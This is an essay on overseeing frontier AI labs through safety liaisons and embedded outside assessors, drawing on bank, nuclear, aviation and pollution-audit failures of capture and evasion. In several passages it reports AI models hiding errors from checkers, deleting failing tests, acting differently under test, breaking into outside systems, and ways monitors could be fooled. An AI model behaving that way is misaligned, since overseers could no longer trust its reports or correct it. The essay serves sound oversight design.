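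A clever colleague could guess from this that the project has changed how the model reasons. That is a real leak, but probably a tolerable one, because a safety researcher who guesses that the reasoning has become shorter still doesn't know how the project shortened it without hurting performance, which is what a rival would pay for. In a bank, somebody who guesses right can make money the same afternoon. An AI company can therefore reasonably tell its safety team more than a bank tells its traders.

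The project's leader shouldn't have the final say over the wording. A reasonable rule would let the security officer remove details but not the conclusion, and give the named director both the private note and the reworded version. The director could then check whether the warning has become too vague to act on.

### When only the liaison knows of a danger

Suppose the liaison concludes that the model hides its mistakes from the people who check its work, and the project's leader disagrees. Nobody else with the skill to judge who is right has access, and the named director, whose background is in finance, lacks that skill.

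NASA's joint document would help this director by separating the facts both sides accept from the points they dispute. Both sides might agree that the model deleted failing tests in 31 of 4,000 runs and disagree only about whether it did so to conceal them. The director can bring one specialist into the project to examine those 31 runs, and delay internal deployment in the meantime. The deputy can give a second opinion sooner, and should read the evidence before hearing the liaison's opinion of it. If the danger is urgent, NASA's rules let both sides present the case orally and write it up afterwards.

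The design works less well if the liaison knows of a danger but keeps quiet out of doubt or loyalty to the team. Overseers can lose their independence gradually. The company could require the liaison to sign a statement at every milestone, even when there is nothing to report. A missing statement would alert the director, and a liaison who wanted to hide something would have to sign a false one.

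### A project too secret for the liaison's manager

If the liaison's manager is not allowed to know what the project does, the manager will rely mainly on the project's leader to judge the liaison's work. The liaison then formally reports to someone outside the project but in practice depends on the leader's assessment.

The simplest remedy is to give the manager clearance. A company that trusts forty researchers with a method can usually find one safety manager to trust with it too. If it can't, the named director should receive the liaison's findings, while the manager judges what is visible from outside the project: whether the statements arrived on time, whether the deputy agreed with them, and whether past warnings proved accurate once the company lifted the secrecy.

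Banks generally let compliance or legal staff and a few senior managers see the watch list. But in 1990 the SEC's staff found a few firms where the investment bankers alone decided what went on it. Compliance staff at those firms could not tell whether the head of investment banking habitually waited too long to add entries.

Staff who can see across information barriers need monitoring too. *Information Barriers at Broker-Dealers* (Rocklen and Catalano, 2012) summarises the SEC's *Staff Summary Report on Examinations of Information Barriers* (2012), which covered 19 firms. Some of these firms neither recorded nor monitored the confidential information given to senior executives "above the wall", many of whom also managed sales and trading. Some firms' email reviews did not cover the compliance department. An AI company should therefore record what the liaison, the manager and the director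 open, just as it does for researchers.

If a chief executive insists that no director can know about a project, the liaison has nobody to escalate to, and the company should not let the project start. If a government secrecy rule prevents directors from knowing, the board needs a member with the right clearance.

### A project that nobody declared

The rule that every restricted project needs a liaison has no effect if a leader never declares the project restricted. Control rooms have the same weakness, since they depend on deal teams to report their own deals. Pinedo notes that these reports could arrive late. Bankers sometimes promise confidentiality by email or verbally, and none of the 19 firms said it had a way to detect such promises if nobody told the control room.

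Declaring a restricted project late can be as harmful as never declaring it. Some banks didn't put a deal on a monitoring list until a client had formally hired them, when the bankers might already have known about it for weeks. An AI project's leader could delay declaring it for just as long by calling it "exploratory". The company should therefore define a restricted project by observable facts. It could count any project whose access list excludes the safety function and which uses more than a set amount of computing power, whatever its leader calls it.

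Banks also stopped relying only on self-reporting. According to Rocklen and Catalano, some gave compliance staff direct access to the bankers' deal-management system, and some reviewed earlier activity in case a report had come late. Pinedo adds that some control rooms checked committee minutes and lists of upcoming deals. An AI company could check similar records, such as requests for computing power, new access lists and orders for isolated machines. Someone on the safety team could compare these every week with the list of projects that have a liaison and ask about any that don't match. The comparison should include projects that closed and later resumed, because some banks had no way to notice when a dormant deal restarted.

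These checks would probably find a large training run, because it needs thousands of processors and somebody to pay for them. But a few researchers testing an idea on a handful of machines could stay off every list, and the company would then depend on one of them to report the work.

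## Outside assessors working inside the lab

A safety liaison is still an employee, so their reassurance does little to convince outsiders. An embedded assessor, who works inside the company for an outside organisation, can read training records, question the staff who made them, and publish conclusions that the company didn't write.

Outsiders have usually tested AI models remotely. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams examine early versions of its models before release, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests in areas including deception, offensive cybersecurity and laboratory planning. A tester who works only through an interface sends the model prompts and scores its answers. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated the model as a chatbot and prompted it as a user would. Testing of this kind can show that a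 finished model can do something dangerous, but it reveals little about how the company trained the model or how its own staff use it.

### What a product test can't show

A model that passes a test of whether it lets people shut it down may be well behaved, or the company may have trained it to pass that test. The tester sees the same answers in both cases. John Steidley, chief of staff at the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, has argued that only access to material such as training data and evaluation logs can show which explanation is right, as TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports.

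Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Apollo Research found this in earlier work with OpenAI, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Records of a model's everyday work inside the company should be less affected, since that work looks less like a test.

Some warning signs appear during training. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users. The evidence was in training records, which someone testing the finished model through an interface would not have seen. OpenAI found this itself, so the case doesn't prove that a company needs outsiders to notice such things.

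Testing before release also comes too late for a model the company already uses, and never happens if the company plans no release, as in the hypothetical restricted project. METR argued in January 2025 that pre-deployment testing is inadequate for this reason. In 2026 it tried something closer to embedding. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and later a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. This is probably the best evidence for embedding so far, because a company's internal monitoring isn't part of its product, so product testing would not have exposed these flaws.

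### METR's exercise with four companies

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot in which METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies would start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report, which the companies saw in draft a week ahead but had no right to approve.

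METR designed the exercise to be repeated at regular intervals, whether or not a company was about to release anything. This closes a gap left by testing tied to product releases. But until a company approved the use of its information, it could have withdrawn without the public ever learning of it. METR says it offered this exit because it needed good working relationships, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also says the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability. The pilot clearly didn't guarantee access, since companies could leave with no known consequence.

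### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days on OpenAI's premises, four more than first planned. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, say they aimed to understand independently how the models behaved. They focused on 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. They could therefore explain part of what had happened, but could not assess whether OpenAI's response would prevent a recurrence.

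The amount of material was a bigger problem than the scope. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, The Decoder reports. Three people splitting only those actions over six eight-hour days would each have had to read about two a minute without a break, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details, according to Mother Jones.

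An investigator can catch a bad summary by opening the transcript, but can open only a few in six days. An AI reader might also deliberately hide misbehaviour by the model it is reading about, especially if the two are versions of the same system. METR warned in October that AI systems could start to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A team that stays for months can test its AI readers by planting transcripts of known misbehaviour among the real ones and counting how many the readers flag, but a team on a two-day visit would hardly have time to do that and investigate as well.

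### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies promised a more permanent arrangement on 12 September. Amodei made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan to slow AI progress, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match him.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. No other evaluator has top-tier access yet. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working on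 an arrangement with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and is in talks with Hugging Face.

The table sets METR's terms there beside Apollo's, the most detailed of the four arrangements that OpenAI announced on 16 November.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers |
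| Systems | Company laptops and tools like those of the risk teams | OpenAI devices; relevant code, training data, reasoning transcripts and intermediate versions of models |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and, by default, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share as with colleagues | Approved employees, chosen by OpenAI; Apollo may suggest names |
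| Publishing what staff say | No attestation rule reported | Apollo needs independent evidence or a company attestation |
| Disputes | METR may question redactions in public | Apollo may explain the effect of redactions and refused attestations |
| Cooling-off period | None reported | None reported |
| Funding | Anthropic's criteria rule out financial dependence on the company | No terms reported |

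METR can access anything at Anthropic outside the excluded categories, while Apollo can access only what it and OpenAI have agreed to open. This difference probably matters more than any single row of the table. An assessor who knows what to look for can manage with a list of agreed files, but one looking for problems that nobody has thought of needs to be able to explore beyond such a list.

Assessors could still miss something important because Anthropic excludes architecture from what it shares, and some designs let a model reason without leaving readable text. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company says it will generally try to share architecture, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

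Anthropic's comparison to the risk teams has a less obvious limit, which is that an assessor with similar access can see only what those teams can see. In the hypothetical restricted project, the company had left out its safety staff, so an assessor with equal access would not have known about the project either. OpenAI's terms would not have helped, because an assessor can't agree on access to a model they haven't heard of. An embedded assessor therefore needs a complete list of projects, or a liaison inside each one who can tell the assessor it exists.

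The other three assessors at OpenAI are METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed in its largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run, according to OpenAI's announcement as quoted by thezvi. In a second assessment, still under discussion in November, it would test the monitors. Transluce will judge whether OpenAI's safety evaluations after training are adequate, and in 2027 plans to study how the company uses the results to decide on a release, as Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which is useful but closer to consulting than to oversight.

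### Who may talk to the assessor

The two companies' terms differ most in practice on conversations with staff. At OpenAI, if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo may ask OpenAI to approve more people. There are fair reasons for a list. It keeps an assessor from learning secrets unrelated to the assessment, and it spares an engineer from guessing what is safe to say.

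If an engineer who isn't on the list found that the model had altered its grading program, they couldn't tell the assessor without their employer finding out. Many people would say nothing, and those with the most worrying information would have the most to lose. Company attestation doesn't solve this, because it applies only after a conversation has happened. A better rule would let any employee with access to the project approach the assessor privately, and would restrict what the assessor may publish afterwards. METR proposed private staff interviews the day before Anthropic announced its terms.

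Cooling-off periods would address a different leak, the knowledge an assessor takes from one lab's project to a rival's. This is a practical question because METR now has arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic relies on barriers inside METR, where even researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. Barriers protect documents well, but they can't do much about what someone remembers after changing teams. A gap of several months would make that knowledge less valuable, since training methods change fast, but it would also keep experts from work that few others can do.

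### Altman's pledge and what OpenAI delivered

In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow. Only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, Von Arx said, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Transluce, one of the assessors, says its assessment isn't comparable to employee-level access. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed. Thezvi welcomes the programme and considers its assessors credible and its questions valuable, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

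OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, called the access deep and said it covered the tools and models that matter most for key safety claims. The field does lack a settled standard, but Altman's promise didn't depend on one, since he compared evaluators with employees. OpenAI could answer that most employees in a compartmentalized company see only their own projects, though they can usually talk to colleagues who sit near them without asking for approval.

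The disagreement became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI considered the assessment to cover only one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said assessors had access to the company's largest training run to date, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

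The two accounts can both be accurate, because the run Chen described is a reinforcement learning run, which is one part of training. The question is whether that is enough for the four claims Apollo has to assess:

1. Training did not reward the model for subversion, meaning secret work against its developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
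4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

Records of one training run are directly relevant to the first claim and somewhat useful for the fourth, but they can't show what models did while OpenAI's staff were using them. OpenAI has divided the assessment into two stages, so Chen may mean that other access will follow. But the whole assessment lasts four months, and if records arrive in the last month, six people will have little time to read them. Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

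Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't easily judge the dispute. A neutral person could have settled it privately by looking at the requests. The published accounts of the two companies' terms include no such procedure, so an assessor's main remedy is to complain in public, which works better for a well-known organisation than for a small one that hopes for another contract. A log of each request, with its date and the company's answer, would help in both cases, and Apollo could publish it with sensitive details removed.

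### One more person to bribe or hack

An embedded assessor gives a spy another person to approach and, unlike an employee, a second organisation's computers to attack. METR's precautions are a reasonable example of what a lab can ask for. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to material that only some of its own staff may see. When a developer lends it an unreleased model, the model gets an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation can see its outputs. New staff practise handling awkward questions in live mock sessions. METR also warns them that confirming they *lack* access to something can reveal information.

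These precautions partly worked in the two security incidents that METR (2026) disclosed in August. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material ran AI agents on a personal cloud server. A software flaw turned off the login check without warning, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, then used about $600,000 worth of credits on public models over three weeks. METR didn't notice at first because its evaluations routinely use huge amounts of computing power. The attacker gained no access to unreleased models because the researcher didn't have any.

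In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to phish its staff. At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database of unpublished evaluation results. The database was supposed to hold only output from non-sensitive models, but someone had mistakenly added some sensitive output. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had touched the same system in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or took anything. The confidentiality levels protect material only if people file it at the right level. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

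Both incidents happened on systems outside any AI company's control, which is an argument for embedding assessors in the lab. If six assessors read training records on Anthropic's laptops, the records stay under Anthropic's monitoring and a break-in at METR would expose less. The drawback is that Anthropic may be able to see what the assessors are reading.

It is harder to protect what the assessors remember, and they may know more than most insiders because they work across many projects. Still, if 300 employees could already read the same records, six assessors would add only 2% to the number of people a spy could approach. A company can reduce the risk by vetting assessors like its own staff. A company that keeps hiring researchers by the dozen could not reasonably refuse all assessors because of this risk.

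### What six people can cover

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. He expects six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with documents, and to leave some unread.

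He is surely right that six people can't read everything, but how much that matters depends on the claim they are checking. To show that a safeguard fails, an assessor needs only one good counterexample, and a single METR employee found several in three weeks at Anthropic. Apollo's six people have a lot of time to look for counterexamples, with about 500 working days between them over four months, compared with at most 18 for the Hugging Face investigation.

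Showing that something never happened is much harder. Suppose Apollo reads 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts of internal use and finds no attempt at subversion. If *p* is the share of transcripts that contain an attempt, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^3000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001, so Apollo could be 95% confident that fewer than one transcript in a thousand contains an attempt. If the company's agents produce a million transcripts a month, there could still be almost 1,000 attempts every month. The calculation also holds only if Apollo's readers recognise every attempt they see.

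A small team can learn more by testing the company's own monitors, which check large numbers of transcripts. It can insert staged attempts and measure how many the monitors catch. If they catch 95 out of 100, and the staged attempts resemble real ones, then a month without alarms is much stronger evidence than 3,000 clean transcripts. But the staged attempts may not resemble real ones, because a capable model may try something the assessors didn't think to stage.

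Krell proposes that the number of embedded staff grow as models become more capable. A larger staff could follow several training runs at once, and some of them could explore without a fixed question. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so money may not be the constraint. Few people understand frontier training well enough to question it, and most of them already work for the companies that need assessing.

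## How embedded overseers are captured or evaded

An assessor with a company laptop and a desk in the lab can still fail to tell the public anything useful. One cause is capture, in which the overseer comes to serve the lab's interests. In the hypothetical restricted project, a captured assessor would have read about the altered grading program and left it out of the report. Another cause is evasion, in which the lab hides, stages or reroutes activity so that an honest overseer does not see it. In the same project, someone would have removed the runs that showed the altered program from the transcripts before the assessor received them.

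Capture and evasion need different remedies. Wider access doesn't help if the assessor already knows about a problem and keeps quiet, and even an independent assessor can't report what they weren't allowed to see. Both end in a clean report, so outsiders can't tell them apart. The assessor's working notes may show which one happened. If the problem appears in the notes but not in the report, somebody suppressed it. If it appears in neither, the company may have hidden it, or the assessor may have seen it and not understood it.

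### Five routes to capture

The most familiar route to capture is money, because an assessor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to keep it happy. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

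Career hopes can have the same effect without any payment. An examiner who hopes to work for the company in two years, probably on a much higher salary, has a reason not to make enemies there. Friendship matters too, because it is hard to call a team careless after eating lunch with them for six months. Duflo and colleagues mention research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

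An overseer may also depend on the company's expertise. If only the company's engineers can explain a system, the overseer learns from them what counts as normal and may adopt their view of what is dangerous. Some of the pressure comes from the overseer's own superiors, who have to deal with the company's executives and may want a milder report than the overseer wrote.

Closing one route to capture can leave others open. For example, paying an assessor from a neutral fund doesn't end the assessor's friendships with lab staff or protect an examiner from a timid boss.

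### Bank examiners at the New York Fed

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, so the record of resident bank examiners is relevant. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the largest American banks and stations staff inside them. David Beim, then a finance professor at Columbia University, told the Senate that the New York Fed's president invited him to study systemic risk in late spring 2009 (Beim, 2014). He had already advised the Fed on how it examined banks.

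Beim found that managers used consensus decisions and layers of vetting to weaken findings, according to an article on Common Dreams (2014). Examiners kept quiet for fear of making a mistake or contradicting their superiors. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." PropertyCasualty360 (2014) reports that senior Fed officers asked him to delete the remark and that he refused.

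Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 as an examiner at Goldman Sachs and was fired about seven months later. She had concluded that the bank lacked a proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said her superiors pressed her to change that finding. She secretly recorded meetings, and in one of them a senior supervisor called a Goldman deal "legal but shady". The Fed's team then asked questions about the deal but did not stop it. According to CU Times (2014), Segarra claimed that the Fed had not acted on Beim's recommendations and fired her for doing so, while the Fed strongly denied that its culture had stayed the same. A judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds in 2014. The recordings are good evidence of how supervisors talked about Goldman, but they are not enough to establish why she was fired.

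Segarra was not the only one to complain. The record of a U.S. Senate hearing that year, *Senate Hearing 113-570*, refers to troubling reports from former employees about examination teams, including the one at JPMorgan.

These examiners had legal powers and offices inside the banks, which is more than any AI assessor has, so better access would not have fixed the problems Beim described. Most of the trouble seems to have come from the examiners' superiors, who softened the findings of staff on site. METR or Apollo could have the same weakness if their managers worry more than their embedded staff do about not being invited back.

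### Inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. It normally limits inspectors to seven years at one plant to preserve their objectivity.

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity about the size of a football through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the high-pressure coolant. The corrosion had grown for years while inspectors worked on the site.

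The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known of signs of leakage and corrosion but had not recognised how serious they were, a failure that was neither capture nor evasion. In autumn 2001, NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year, but the agency instead accepted the owner's offer to shut down in mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had largely driven this decision, which looks much more like capture. The owner had also misled the agency about its own earlier inspections of the lid. In 2006 the owner accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements, and it agreed to pay $28 million.

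The rotation rule had no bearing on the missed rust or the delay. The inspectors who missed the rust needed specialist knowledge, and a newcomer would have known less about the plant. The managers who agreed to the delay worked at headquarters, where the limit on tours at a plant didn't apply.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers carry out much of its certification work. Boeing pays its employees who do this work and manages their careers, though they are supposed to represent the FAA. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw around 1,500 of them. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX, according to the transportation department's inspector general.

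Two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a false reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure in the role. The committee also described FAA managers overruling their own specialists after Boeing objected.

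Here too, the overseers were evaded as well as captured. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived an FAA group about how MCAS worked. The group, which was responsible for pilot training, learned what the software could do only after the first crash.

The safety liaison is in a similar position to these Boeing employees because the company also pays the liaison. But the liaison has protections they lacked, which are the manager outside the project, the named director, and pay that doesn't depend on a launch date. The FAA delegated so much partly because it lacked the people to do the work itself, and an AI regulator would be tempted to do the same from the start.

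### The Gujarat experiment

These cases show how oversight failed, but not how much any remedy would have helped. The strongest evidence on remedies comes from a two-year field experiment that Duflo and colleagues ran with the state pollution regulator in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, each of the most polluting plants there had been required to submit a yearly audit from an outside firm that it chose and paid. Auditors visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent their figures to the regulator. Everyone involved thought the system worked badly. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, well below the cost of taking and analysing all the samples, so some auditors presumably made numbers up.

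The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a treatment group and left 240 under the old rules. The treatment had four parts:

1. The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which the plant had to use.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
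4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the backchecks.

The researchers based the bonus on a score for each auditor's accuracy. For each pollutant, they divided the gap between the auditor's reading and the backcheck by the standard deviation of the backcheck readings, to make pollutants comparable. They averaged the results separately for water and air, then averaged the two. A score of zero meant a perfect match. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

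Late in the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks at plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. Auditors at these plants had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They had reported 7% of readings for particulates, a common air pollutant, as above the limit, while the backchecks found 59% above it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

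The treatment cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time also reported higher pollution at the treatment plants. So at least part of the improvement came from changing the terms on which auditors worked, rather than from finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audit, plants in the treatment group emitted 0.21 standard deviations less pollution than the others, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues think the plants cut pollution because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports and act on them. That expectation was reasonable because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment.

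The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A flat fee without backchecks would leave auditors open to side payments, and backchecks would do little if a reputation for leniency still won an auditor new clients. Some false reporting also continued. At plants in the treatment group, auditors put 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

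### Volkswagen's cars and Uber's fake app

Even an honest auditor with good incentives can get a misleading reading if a plant reduces its emissions for the visit. In Gujarat, auditors scheduled their visits in advance, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that plants could have run their filters harder on those days.

Volkswagen automated this kind of staging. It equipped about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had run. The car used its pollution controls fully during a test, so honest testers with working instruments got misleading results. On the road, the software cut the controls back, and American regulators said that some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal amount of nitrogen oxides.

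The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, exposed the fraud largely by accident. It commissioned West Virginia University to test diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments, expecting to show that American diesels were clean. In 2014 the researchers reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. California's regulator then ran its own tests, and Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, after officials refused to approve its 2016 models without an explanation.

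Uber evaded inspectors by identifying them. In 2014 it was operating in Portland, Oregon, without the city's permission, and officials tried to catch its drivers by ordering rides. Uber used a program called Greyball to spot these officials, for example by checking who often opened the app near government offices and whose credit card came from a police credit union. The program then showed them cars that did not exist. The inspectors could hardly have discovered this by ordering more rides. Current and former employees revealed the program to the New York Times, which published the story in March 2017.

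Volkswagen was caught by a measurement it had not prepared for, and Uber was caught by its own staff. AI assessors could use both kinds of check. An AI company knows which accounts belong to its assessors, so it could in principle send their questions to a better-behaved version of the model, much as Uber showed inspectors a false map. To test for this, assessors could pick a few employees at random and ask the same questions from their machines. They could also talk privately with staff, so OpenAI's restrictions on who may talk to Apollo are not only inconvenient but also make evasion harder to detect.

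No published evidence suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI has staged anything for its assessors. But METR acknowledged in 2025 that its method of reviewing Anthropic's risk report would not be reliable if a developer tried to game it.

### Rotation

Rotation ends friendships before they grow too strong and makes it harder for an overseer to trade lenience now for a job later. The evidence that it works is weak. Gujarat's old rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, yet almost a third of auditors' readings were false. As long as the plant chose the next auditor, every auditor gained from being known as lenient. The New York Fed supervisor whom Beim quoted saw capture set in within three weeks, which is too soon for any practical rotation to prevent.

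Rotation also reduces expertise. If an assessor needs three months to learn a lab's systems, learning takes up a quarter of a one-year tour but less than 4% of a seven-year one. Seven years is far too long in AI, where a lab's staff and methods may be unrecognisable after two. A team of six could replace two people every eight months, so that everyone serves two years and four experienced members always remain. This would add three people a year to those who know the company's secrets, a security risk that nuclear inspectors mostly don't pose.

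### Central payment and random assignment

When a central fund pays the overseers, the company they oversee can't reward a favorable report or withhold money after a harsh one. The fund in Gujarat paid nearly twice the usual price for an audit, and most of the extra money went to work that auditors had previously skipped. Higher fees are probably not enough without checks. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospitals in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption in purchasing only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

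Someone also has to fill the fund and decide who gets the money. If AI companies pay into it voluntarily, the largest contributor can threaten to leave. A compulsory levy avoids this, but it needs a law.

Random assignment stops a company from choosing a lenient assessor. The 42 audit firms that worked in the Gujarat sample in the first year were similar enough for a lottery to make sense, but AI assessors are not interchangeable. A lottery could send biosecurity specialists to look for hidden misbehaviour in a training run. Limiting the lottery to organisations qualified for a particular task might leave only two or three for many tasks, and the company's security team would have to vet all of them beforehand. It may be simpler for an independent body to choose an assessor suited to the task, though companies would then lobby that body.

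### Unannounced checks and second teams

Unannounced checks are the only remedy here that works well against both problems. A surprise backcheck catches an auditor who invents readings, and a surprise visit catches a plant that cleans up for the auditor. AI companies could allow something similar at little expense by letting an assessor pick a random day from the past month and request every transcript from it. The company could not prepare for that day because it would already have passed. The check would work only if the company had kept the records and not altered them.

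A surprise visit in person is harder to arrange, because a secure site can't admit a stranger on demand. The company would have to clear the visitors months ahead and leave the date open. The visitors could choose one project and ask to see what it was running that morning, without needing to be escorted around the entire building.

A second team is useful if it has nothing to gain from agreeing with the first. The engineering colleges that did the backchecks in Gujarat were not eligible to audit those plants, so the plants were not potential customers. Duflo and colleagues also cite research on a credit rating agency whose internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with business. Disagreement between the two teams predicted which products the agency would later downgrade.

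At an AI lab, a second team could reread a sample of the transcripts that an embedded assessor had cleared. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, a second review by a corrosion specialist might have understood the signs that the inspectors passed over. However, a second team would add to the number of people who know the lab's secrets, and it may overlook the same things as the first if both have the same training.

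### Accenture and Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own assessors, as Gujarat's plants used to choose their own auditors. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. The Indian Express carried the Reuters story as *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

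In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. This is the clearest conflict of interest, because Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic also said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, but neither source exists yet, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

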